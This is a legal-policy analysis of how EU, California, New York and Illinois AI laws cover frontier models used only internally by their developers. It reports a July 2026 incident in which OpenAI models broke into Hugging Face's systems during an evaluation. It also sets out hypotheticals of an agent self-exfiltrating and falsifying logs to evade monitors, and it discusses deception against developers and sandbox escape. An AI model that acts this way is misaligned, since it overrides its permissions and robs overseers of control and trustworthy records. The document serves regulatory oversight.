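Two provisions exempt research, and the July 2026 amendments did not remove them. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, an unofficial copy of the consolidated text, still lists research exclusions. The scope of these exclusions matters most for a model that helps train its successor. For example, a developer's staff might use a general-purpose model to write training code, run experiments and generate data for the next model, which the developer plans to sell.

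Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company builds and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The assisting model probably would not qualify, because the developer trained it for a wide range of tasks and its staff are likely to use it for more than research. Recital 25 also distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research, and the successor that the model helps build is a product.

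The developer might instead build a research system around the general-purpose model and claim the exemption for that system. Pistillo leaves open whether this could work, because Article 2(6) refers to systems *or* models. Even so, the developer would have to show that the work was scientific rather than product-oriented, and the Act defines neither term.

Pistillo looks for a definition in REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which also treats scientific and product-oriented research differently. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research can extend to full-scale production. By analogy, small experiments on how a model computes its answers would be scientific research. So would work on "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they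 can study the misbehaviour. Work to use chips more efficiently in a training run would be product-oriented.

The analogy has limits, as Pistillo concedes. Some scientific projects are enormous, such as the Large Hadron Collider, and under EU data protection law, scientific research is interpreted broadly to include privately funded work and technological development. A model's purpose can also be hard to determine. An internal model might discover a new learning method that looks like basic science, and the developer might use it in all its products a year later. But a model that routinely works on the training run of a planned product is not a borderline case.

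Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a system or model before anyone places it on the market or puts it into service. The exemption covers work on a successor model still in training, but not the model assisting with that work, which the developer is already using for its intended purpose. Recital 25 confirms that the Act applies once research leads to a system that the developer puts into service.

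A developer may be testing a model and using it for work at the same time. Anthropic reported that it deployed several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during late-stage training for "provisional internal use and evaluation", and that more and more staff adopted them. At first this might count as testing under Article 2(8). It is difficult to call a snapshot only a test once many employees depend on it for ordinary work, but the Act does not specify when use goes beyond testing.

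The exclusion in the definition of a general-purpose model gives the developer a better argument than either exception. It covers models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", and a model that helps to build its successor literally fits those words. Recital 97 limits the exclusion to models used *solely* for these purposes, but the article does not. But if building the model into an internal system counts as placing it on the market, the exclusion no longer applies. The argument is therefore circular, and a court would have to decide which provision to apply first.

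### Duties during development

Some duties can apply to a model before release even if Pistillo's argument fails. The Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pre-training run that gives the model its general capabilities, and as including the same developer's later work on the model, before or after release. For models with systemic risk, the guidelines require the provider to assess and reduce the risks continuously throughout that lifecycle.

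The notification of systemic risk can be due even earlier, because under the guidelines developers should estimate their training compute before pre-training starts. They give the estimate to two significant figures and explain their method.

These early duties clearly make sense for a model that the developer intends to sell, but it is less clear that they bind a developer that never intends to sell. The guidelines require risk assessment for "each model", but technical documentation and a training summary only for models placed on the market. A company with an internal-only model could accept the Commission's view of the lifecycle and still deny that it is a provider.

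The Code of Practice contains more specific commitments on systemic risk, several of which concern internal use:

- Measure 1.2 requires signatories to assess risks along the entire lifecycle, including by lighter evaluations at points that they choose in advance, such as a stage of training.
- Measure 4.2 allows them to continue developing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable.
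- Measure 7.1 requires the Model Report to cover internal use and to explain how the risks and safeguards of the versions in use differ.
- Measure 7.6 requires an updated report when a material change, for example in the model's capabilities or use, undermines the reasons for accepting its risks.
- Commitment 9 covers serious incidents along the entire lifecycle, so signatories must track and report them before release as well as after.

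A report under Measure 7.1 could reveal a good deal about a model that is also on sale. If a developer sells a model with strong safeguards and its researchers use a version without them, the report should describe both versions. The Code also lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, so signatories must consider it in their assessments. But developers largely decide for themselves whether a later change is material enough to require an update.

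The Model Report is still due only when the model is placed on the market. Before then, the main document the AI Office receives is the signatory's Safety and Security Framework, which describes the company's general process for managing risk and gives far less detail about any particular model. The developer may therefore have assessed an internal model several times before it has to report the results to anyone.

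If Pistillo is right that a model is on the market as soon as it is part of an internal system in service, the Model Report is due by the first internal use. So is the public summary of training content, which could reveal a model that the company had kept secret. This is a large consequence to derive from one sentence of a recital, and it gives developers a strong reason to contest the reading. The Code cannot settle the matter, because its commitments set out how to comply with the Act and do not widen the range of models the Act covers.

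### Staff outside the EU

The Act can apply to developers based outside the EU. An American company that gives staff in an EU office access to an internal system arguably puts that system into service in the EU. Through those staff, the company is also a deployer under Article 2(1)(b), since the term covers anyone using an AI system under its own authority.

The case for coverage is much weaker if only the same company's American staff use the system. Article 2(1)(c) applies the Act to foreign providers and deployers when the system's output is used in the EU. Pistillo suggests that this could happen if an internal system outside the EU produced research that the company then shared with EU staff. But Article 2(1)(c) concerns systems, while the duties on models still depend on placing the model on the EU market. Sharing a research result also does not put the system that produced it into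 service in the EU.

The Commission's example of essential internal processes might cover more models. An American model could be essential to building a product that its developer sells in Europe, and the first half of the example does not specify where the process must take place. But the example describes placing a model on the *EU* market, so it would be hard to apply to a model that nobody in the EU has used. Pistillo notes that the meaning of "on the Union market" remains unclear here.

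A developer could avoid the question by denying its EU offices access to the system. Suppliers can already do something similar under the guidelines, because a company that clearly excludes use of its model in the EU does not become the model's provider there if a customer later brings it in anyway. Weil advises American suppliers that want to stay outside the Act to put this exclusion in their contracts. An internal access restriction would be even easier, since the developer controls both the system and the accounts.

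If the developer later sold the model in the EU, the Act would apply to it regardless of where staff had used it before. The location of staff therefore matters most for models that the developer never sells in the EU, and for other models in the months before their sale there.

### OpenAI's internal-only research model

Andrš raises the question of scope because of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI later reported that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in.

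The model is very likely general-purpose. The Commission's indicative test is whether a model can generate language and took more than 10^23 computing operations to train, which is a low threshold for a frontier developer. The Act would also presume systemic risk if the model's training passed a separate compute threshold. In that case, OpenAI probably could not rely on the exemption for purely internal processes.

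OpenAI's best defence would be that it was testing the model. If staff had used it only for evaluations, Article 2(8) would probably exclude it. If they were already using it for ordinary research, OpenAI had put it into service as part of a system, and a later test would not reverse that. Calling it a "research model" would not qualify it for the scientific exception, because OpenAI would have to show that it had developed the model solely for science and not to improve its products.

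How OpenAI labels a model could also matter. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* quotes the company's first announcement, which referred to "an even more capable pre-release model". If this was the model that OpenAI later called internal-only, the company had described it both as a future product and as one that would stay in-house. Calling it pre-release makes the lifecycle duties easier to apply, while calling it internal-only supports the argument that OpenAI was never the model's provider.

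Coverage would also require a link to the EU, most obviously that staff there could use the model. An intrusion into a European server probably would not create that link just because the victim was there. Article 2 applies based on where a company supplies or uses AI and where people use its output, and it would be strange to describe the intrusion as use of the output in Europe.

OpenAI informed the AI Office about the incident. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Act made this incident reportable but may not do so for future ones. According to Transformer, the evaluation also involved versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual guardrails. OpenAI offers GPT-5.6 Sol to customers, and under the Commission's guidelines, an unguarded version that OpenAI made itself is still the same model, so the duties on the released product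 extend to it. If the internal-only model had acted alone, however, OpenAI could have argued that the Act did not require a report.

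## California's law: public reports on released models, confidential summaries on internal use

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers models used only by their developer as well as models on sale. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning, whether or not it is released. A developer must publish a report on a model it releases, while the largest developers describe the risks of internal use to the state in confidence.

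California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act defines two tiers of developers. A frontier developer is any company that has trained or started training a frontier model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the safety disclosure duties apply only to large frontier developers.

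The Act is concerned with catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
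- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The risk can come from developing, storing or using a model as well as from deploying it. But the definition leaves out many harms that customers care about, such as biased hiring decisions. It also leaves out how fast a model is automating its developer's research, unless that speed creates a risk of one of the listed kinds of conduct.

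### What a developer publishes on release

Under the Act, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". One outside customer is enough, even if it does not pay. Sharing the model with a third party mainly for help developing or evaluating it does not count, so a developer can send an unreleased model to outside safety testers without having to publish anything. Employees are not third parties in the ordinary sense, so staff use is not deployment, no matter how many employees use the model. The Act does not specify whether a sister company is a third party.

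A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. An ordinary frontier developer has to include only basic facts:

- its website and a way for people to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages the model works in and the kinds of output it produces
- its intended uses and any general restrictions on use

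These facts don't show how the model performed in safety tests, but a large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and anything else it did to follow its own published framework.

Developers can put all this in a system card or model card, which the biggest companies were already publishing. Legislative staff observed in a September 2025 analysis of the bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), that these cards vary so much in depth that some models can seem safer than others when they are not. The Act does little to correct this, because it sets no standard for the tests. A developer summarises whatever assessments its framework calls for. It can remove passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes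 what kind of material it removed and why, and keeps the original for five years.

The report covers the model that the developer is releasing. The developer does not have to disclose in it how staff used the model beforehand, or whether a version with fewer safeguards is still running inside the company. The Act deals with internal use in other documents.

### The framework's passages on internal use

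Every large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it. The Act lists ten topics for the framework, two of which deal directly with internal use:

- Section 22757.12(a)(4) covers how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally".
- Section 22757.12(a)(10) covers how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the mechanisms meant to oversee it.

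The framework must also explain how the developer protects the weights of unreleased models from theft or tampering, including by its own staff.

These passages describe procedures. A reader might learn that a company runs certain tests before it lets staff use a new model widely, but not that a particular unreleased model exists, how it did in those tests, or whether it can write to the company's training code. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) interprets the Act as requiring developers to explain why they believe their safeguards are adequate. The Act's wording is looser and requires a developer only to describe how it "approaches" each topic.

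The framework has some force because the Attorney General can seek a penalty from a developer that breaks it. If a company promises to test every model before its researchers rely on it and then skips a test, it has violated the Act even if nothing went wrong. The risk of a penalty also gives companies a reason to promise little. Companies can change the framework too, and have 30 days after a material change to publish the new version with a justification, so new rules for internal use could apply for a month before the public sees them.

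### What "extensively" leaves undefined

The Act does not define "extensively". The word could refer to how many staff use a model, how much computing power they use, how long they have used it, or how important the work is. These measures can conflict. By headcount, five thousand employees who tidy up their emails with a model use it extensively and ten researchers who let it run training experiments overnight do not, although the researchers' use is much closer to the risks that the Act addresses.

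A developer could choose a measure of extensive use in its framework and would then have to follow it. But it may be hard to tell when that measure applies. When use spreads gradually among staff during training, as it did with Claude Opus 4.6, it can become extensive without anyone making the decision that section 22757.12(a)(4) depends on. A good framework would set a limit in advance, such as a number of users or a type of system access, and require a review before the model exceeds it.

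The gap affects the timing of that review more than the Act's coverage. Section 22757.12(a)(10) and the duty to send summaries to the state both apply to internal use on any scale, so a developer cannot avoid them by describing its use as limited.

The law also doesn't define "internal use", which may matter more. Its definition of catastrophic risk lists development, storage, use and deployment separately, so a developer could argue that testing an unfinished model is development rather than internal use. That argument would fail once staff used the model for ordinary work, but it might keep the risks of a dangerous test out of the summaries.

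### The internal-use summary

Under section 22757.12(d), a large frontier developer must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" it makes of the catastrophic risk from using its frontier models internally. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies to the office in writing.

Because summaries are due on set dates, a developer can start using a model internally well before the state learns of it. On the standard schedule, a developer could begin using a model in early January and first report it at the end of March. A slower schedule would lengthen the delay, and the Act sets no maximum interval. It also gives the office no express power to reject a schedule as unreasonable.

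The Act also does not list what a summary must contain. The developer does not have to name the models, count the staff or AI agents using them, describe their permissions or attach test results. The duty covers "any assessment", so it applies only if the developer has carried one out. The developer must assess internal use as its framework describes, but if the framework provides for one assessment a year, there may be little to summarise in the other three quarters. The EU's Model Report is far more detailed, but California can receive its summaries while the model is still used only internally.

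The Act requires the office to restrict access to staff with a specific need to know, and to protect the summaries from intruders. They are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist cannot obtain them by request. Critical safety incident reports and reports from whistleblowers have the same exemption, but the Act treats them differently in other ways:

- The office must review incident reports from developers. The Act includes no such instruction for internal-use summaries.
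- The office and the Attorney General may pass incident and whistleblower reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. That provision does not mention the summaries.
- Anonymised information from incident and whistleblower reports will appear in annual reports. The Act requires no such report on the summaries.

Officials may read the summaries closely and act on them, but the Act does not require them to. It also does not give the office the right to demand the full assessment behind a summary.

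The revenue threshold creates another gap. A company that trains powerful models but sells nothing uses them only internally, and it is unlikely to have $500 million in revenue. Safe Superintelligence could be in this position. If it trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and had no high-earning affiliate, it would have to report critical safety incidents but would not have to produce a framework or submit summaries to the state.

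Before the bill passed, three business groups made a related objection in a joint letter, reproduced in the September analysis. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet argued that the law should depend on a model's risk, not its developer's size, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with an influential model. They were thinking mainly of publicly released models, but their argument applies at least as well to a company that releases nothing.

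### How public assessments became confidential summaries

SB 53 grew out of SB 1047, a bill by the same author, Senator Scott Wiener, that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* recounts that SB 1047 would have required developers to have safety protocols and a means of full shutdown before they began training a model. Its duties would have started long before any release. Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings.

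He then convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. Its report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), proposed an approach called "trust but verify". The September analysis quotes the group's warning that capable systems may learn to deceive their developers and get around oversight. The group concluded that oversight should extend to internal testing and safety controls, and noted that other high-risk technologies commonly have rules on internal deployment.

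Wiener's new bill initially went further on internal use than the final law does. A July 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, also titled *SB 53* (2025), describes a version that required developers to publish on their websites any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Developers would have set their own schedule, specified in days, and could have redacted sensitive passages.

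Amendments of 5 September replaced publication with the confidential summary. The Office of Emergency Services became the only recipient, and it would get a summary where the public would have got the assessment itself, with redactions. The bill lost other provisions that summer too:

| Provision | Earlier in 2025 | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments of internal use | Published, with redactions | Summarised for the state in confidence |
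| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Revenue threshold for the stricter duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | No |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable without injury | Reportable only if it leads to death or injury |

According to the September analysis, these changes were made "to address opposition concerns". It does not match each change to an objection, so the record does not show which argument ended publication. The business groups' letter gives an idea of the concerns. Even after the amendments, the groups called quarterly reporting unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might steal the summaries from the state. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by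 the technology industry. The industry was not united, though, as Anthropic supported the September version and listed the confidential summaries among its requirements.

The Act includes a justification for limiting public access to the reports, because California's constitution requires one when a statute restricts access to official records. The Legislature found that the reports may contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident".

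This is a good reason to withhold some details, since an account of how a model evaded a particular monitor would help anyone who wanted to repeat it. It is a weaker reason to withhold whether a company assessed its internal models that quarter, or how serious it judged the risk to be. Under the July version, redaction could have kept the sensitive details private while making the rest public. But even a heavily redacted report might have alerted competitors to an unannounced model, which companies would have wanted to avoid regardless of the effect on public safety.

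The committee also explained that it wanted the state to receive information about internal use because the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment and transparency reports cover only released models.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

All frontier developers, large or not, must report critical safety incidents. The duty applies whether or not the developer has released the model. The Act lists four kinds:

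| Incident | Must someone die or be injured? |
|---|---|
| "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a model's weights | Yes |
| "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | No, very large property damage can be enough |
| "Loss of control of a frontier model" | Yes |
| A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring | No |

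Deception is therefore the only kind of incident that a developer may have to report before any harm occurs. It counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. The July version did not include the increased-risk condition.

If foreign spies copy the weights of an unreleased model, the developer does not have to report the theft under the Act unless someone is hurt, even though the thieves could later remove every safeguard. If an agent doing internal research copies itself to an outside server and falsifies its logs to hide this from the developer's monitors, the developer must report it if the episode shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. If the agent makes the copy openly because nobody had blocked it, and no harm follows, the episode would probably fall outside all four kinds of reportable incident.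 This limit became important in 2026, when agents under test broke into other organisations' systems.

The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. According to the September analysis, the 15-day report is still due afterwards. The business groups complained that a company may not know all the facts by then, but the Act lets developers amend their reports. New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours.

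Section 22757.13 requires the report to include the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it "was associated with internal use of a frontier model". The last item could eventually show how many serious incidents begin inside developers. Members of the public can also report incidents, though the office may choose not to review these reports. The most useful outside reports of incidents inside a company would probably come from people whose systems an escaped agent had reached.

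### Penalties

The Attorney General can sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million per violation, depending on the severity of the violation. Violations include failing to publish or send a required document, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow the developer's own framework. For the smallest large frontier developer, the maximum for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue, compared with 3% or more under the EU's AI Act.

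Smaller frontier developers must publish the basic transparency report and report incidents, but the law's civil penalties section does not apply to them. A company with little revenue could therefore conceal a critical safety incident in an internal model without being fined under that section.

The Act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. The ban should also cover the confidential summaries, because it is not limited to public statements. But without an audit or a right to see the underlying assessment, the state would usually need someone inside the company to tell it that a summary was misleading.

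### Protection for employees who report

The Act gives its strongest protection to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for disclosing information, or use a contract to stop them, if they reasonably believe the information reveals a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. This protection covers disclosures to the Attorney General, a federal authority, their own superiors, or another covered employee with authority to deal with the problem, but not to the press.

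Large frontier developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company. Whoever reports gets monthly updates, and directors and officers see the reports every quarter, except any that accuse them. If an employee shows in court that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

An engineer who uses an unreleased model every day may know more about its behaviour than anyone in the safety team, but is not necessarily a covered employee. METR notes that California's general whistleblower law still protects all employees in the state who report violations of SB 53. The engineer is therefore protected when reporting that the company broke its framework, but has much weaker protection when reporting that a model seems dangerous even though the company has followed every rule.

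The September amendments to SB 53 removed whistleblower protection for contractors. The committee's analysis noted that this affects outside auditors and red-teamers, who are hired to attack a model to find its weaknesses. These contractors are among the few outsiders who see models before release. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises the late amendments for narrowing eligibility.

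### The first year

The Office of Emergency Services has set up a secure portal for incident reports and internal-use summaries. Its web page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, explains what to submit but gives no figures on submissions received. Anyone can check whether a developer has published its framework and transparency reports, but outsiders have a much harder time telling whether the summaries arrive on time or contain anything useful.

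From 1 January 2027, the office must produce an annual report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The report will be anonymised and aggregated, and the Act does not require separate figures for internal use. The Attorney General must begin annual reports on whistleblower disclosures on the same date. The Department of Technology must also recommend by then whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, which gives the Legislature a chance to reconsider the revenue threshold.

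Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions, because the Act provides no systematic way to verify compliance. This problem is worst for internal use, which journalists and outside researchers know the least about.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) view the Act more favourably in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on its implementation. They describe SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management while empowering government bodies to verify the companies' claims. However, the Act gives those bodies little power to verify. The Attorney General can sue over a false statement, but the Act does not let the Office of Emergency Services inspect a developer or test a model. The report itself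 concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

It also identifies choices that California still has to make, including which companies the policies should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort the information they receive about incidents. The level of detail directly affects oversight of internal use. A more detailed framework could define "extensively" and list the assessments a developer will run on unreleased models, and the Attorney General could then enforce those commitments.

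Singer and colleagues see the Act's main purpose as producing evidence for future policy. The internal-use summaries serve that purpose poorly because legislators are not guaranteed access to them. The report also urges California to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research and development. The summaries would be an obvious place to report early signs of this, but developers only have to summarise assessments of catastrophic risk, and the Act does not list the share of research done by AI among those risks.

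### What the auditor laws of September 2026 add

In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws intended to make outside checks more reliable. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), one sets standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ people to evaluate AI systems, and the other creates a registry of evaluators. They could help a developer or regulator find a competent evaluator, but a registry does not by itself give evaluators access to an internal model.

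Newsom also asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether the state should require evaluators inside the companies that develop the most powerful systems, and whether it should define an adequate audit. These evaluators could compare an internal-use summary with the underlying assessments, which the Office of Emergency Services has no right to see under SB 53. But Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who worked on both laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate, which can create a conflict of interest. Illinois has already decided to require outside audits, starting in 2028.

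## New York and Illinois: registration, faster reports and outside audits

New York and Illinois took most of their laws from California, including the transparency reports on released models and the confidential summaries of internal use. New York adds a register of developers, a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and a regulator that can write further rules. Illinois adds a yearly outside audit. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, but the Illinois audits start a year later.

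Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, having already agreed with the legislature to change it. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". On 27 March 2026 she signed a replacement that repealed the earlier text and renumbered the sections, so commentary from before then can be out of date. For example, Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives a threshold of $100 million in computing costs and a definition of critical harm that starts at 100 deaths. The Act now uses California's thresholds and definition of catastrophic risk.

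### What registration tells the state

From January 2027, a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. The duty does not depend on a release, so a company that only uses its model in-house must register too. California has no such register. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* gives the required contents:

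- the developer's name, and any other names it does business under
- the address of its headquarters and of each office in New York
- anyone who owns 5% or more of a privately held developer, or did in the past five years (for a publicly traded one, only owners of 50% or more)
- three people who can answer questions from the state

The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model gets a new owner. The state publishes a list of developers that have filed.

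None of the listed items identifies a model. A company with four unreleased models could file the same statement as a company with none, and the statement would not show how many staff use those models or what the models can access. However, the state does learn from registration which companies must send it summaries of internal use. If a registered developer sends nothing for a quarter, officials can tell that a summary is missing and know whom to contact.

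The office could ask for more without new legislation. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and section 1429 lets the office consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. The section's examples, which are not exhaustive, include information after an incident and copies of developers' frameworks, but not a list of internally used models. A developer might object to including that list in the statement, because every item the legislature chose for the statement concerns the company and not its models. The office would have a stronger case if it required the list through a separate reporting rule.

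A company that fails to register owes $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing, plus any unpaid assessments. A full year of penalties comes to $365,000, or about 0.07% of revenue for the smallest company the duty covers. The Attorney General could perhaps seek far more, because the Act's main penalty applies to any failure to send a required document. The Paypers reported that when the state opened the registration portal, a spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against companies that do not register.

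### Which internal models have a link to New York

Section 1425 of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) limits the Act to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York ...". A model on general sale meets this condition because it has customers there. The Act covers a model that never leaves the company only if someone develops or operates it at least partly in New York.

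The Act does not define "developed" or "operating". If staff in a company's Manhattan office use a model every day, it is probably operating in part in New York. If one engineer in that office wrote some of the training code, the state could argue that the company developed the model there in part, though this is less certain. If the company trained a model in Texas and only its San Francisco staff can use it, the model has no obvious link to New York, even if the company has registered because of its other models.

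A developer could therefore keep a sensitive model outside the Act by not involving its New York staff in building or using it. The same is true of EU offices under the AI Act. Losing the help of New York staff might be a serious problem for a company with a large research team there, but matter little to one with only a sales office.

The Act also exempts academic research by accredited colleges and universities in the state, as well as Empire AI, a public-private computing consortium.

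### The 72-hour report

New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company therefore cannot delay its report by keeping an investigation open.

Suppose an engineer discovers on Monday morning that an unreleased model has falsified its logs to hide its actions from the developer's monitors. If the evidence already supports a reasonable belief that this was a critical safety incident, the report is due on Thursday morning. By then the company may still not know how long the model had been falsifying logs or whether other copies did the same. The Act lets the company amend the report later, so early reports on internal incidents will probably be short.

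The Act is less clear about whose knowledge starts the reporting period. It refers to facts that the "developer" learns, but a researcher may notice strange behaviour days before anyone in the legal department hears of it. The National Law Review advises companies to record when relevant facts became known and who assessed them. Those records would also help the state check whether a report was late.

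New York also keeps California's requirement to send an alert within 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life. Citing the regulator's page, Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that this alert does not replace the 72-hour report.

The shorter deadline does not make more incidents reportable, because New York uses California's four categories.

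### Internal-use summaries and frameworks

New York requires the same quarterly summaries of internal use as California, but a developer that wants a different schedule needs the office's agreement.

Guidance from the Department of Financial Services, which houses the office, makes each summary due within 30 days after the end of the calendar quarter, according to the National Law Review. The deadlines are 30 April, 30 July, 30 October and 30 January. Fixed dates make a missing summary easy to notice, but they don't give the state early warning. If a developer starts using a new model internally on 2 January 2027, the state may first read about it on 30 April, 118 days later.

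New York officials can do more with the summaries than California officials can. The office may share them with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the Attorney General, while California's provision on sharing reports does not mention the summaries. The Attorney General's staff could then compare a developer's confidential account of its internal models with the promises in its public framework. From 2028, the office's annual report may also include any information the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. The office could therefore publish general findings about internal use, although the Act does not require it to.

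The Act's protection for the summaries appears to contain a drafting error. Section 1422 requires developers to submit them, but the exemption from the state's freedom of information law refers to reports on internal use "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one", which covers public documents. A journalist could therefore argue that the exemption does not cover the summaries. A court would probably reject this argument, because the Act elsewhere requires a confidential way to submit them and limits which officials can see them.

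New York also words the framework duty more strictly. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each of ten topics, including internal use, whereas New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. This wording gives New York's Attorney General a better argument against a framework that covers internal use only vaguely. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the two states' required frameworks identical, which is true of the topics but not of this wording. Like California, New York does not define "extensively."

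New York still has no list of what a summary must contain, and its Act does not expressly give officials the right to see the assessment on which a summary is based. The office could try to use its rulemaking power to specify what summaries must contain.

### Penalties and enforcement bodies in New York

The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. As in California, these penalties apply only to large frontier developers. If a court counted each missed summary as a separate violation, a developer that skipped four could owe up to $10 million in New York, compared with $4 million in California. The Act does not let private individuals sue.

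The state now has two enforcement bodies and a research centre:

- The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) receives registrations, incident reports and summaries. Hochul had announced it earlier in 2026, and its first full-time hire was Marc Gilman, the deputy director for the RAISE Act, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. Its portal opened on 10 November.
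- The AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, which Attorney General Letitia James announced on 17 November, will lead enforcement of the Act, as Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) explains. It was still recruiting lawyers later that month, according to Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026).
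- The New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, at Binghamton University, will test AI systems and help DIGIT to review developers' frameworks. Hochul launched it in November with about 80 researchers.

The centre has no power to enforce the Act, but it could give DIGIT technical expertise that California's Office of Emergency Services may lack. Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech, a co-chair of the centre, said in CBS News's *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* that it would work on how to stop agents escaping from their sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers run them. Developers hold some of the most useful evidence on that problem, and the centre may not be able to get it. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, and that the RAISE Act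 will not close this gap for unreleased models. The centre's researchers could judge whether a framework's plan for internal use makes sense, but they could not check how an internal model behaves.

### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the act's main addition to the California and New York model is a requirement that large frontier developers hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move away from relying on documents that developers write about themselves.

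The audit should cover internal use, because the duties it checks also apply there. LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, a summary of the bill the legislature passed, includes "risks from internal use of frontier models" among the topics a developer's framework must address. An auditor checking compliance with the Act therefore has to consider whether the developer has procedures for those risks and follows them. If the developer promises in its framework to run a test before staff use a new model widely, the auditor could ask for proof that it ran the test on each unreleased model.

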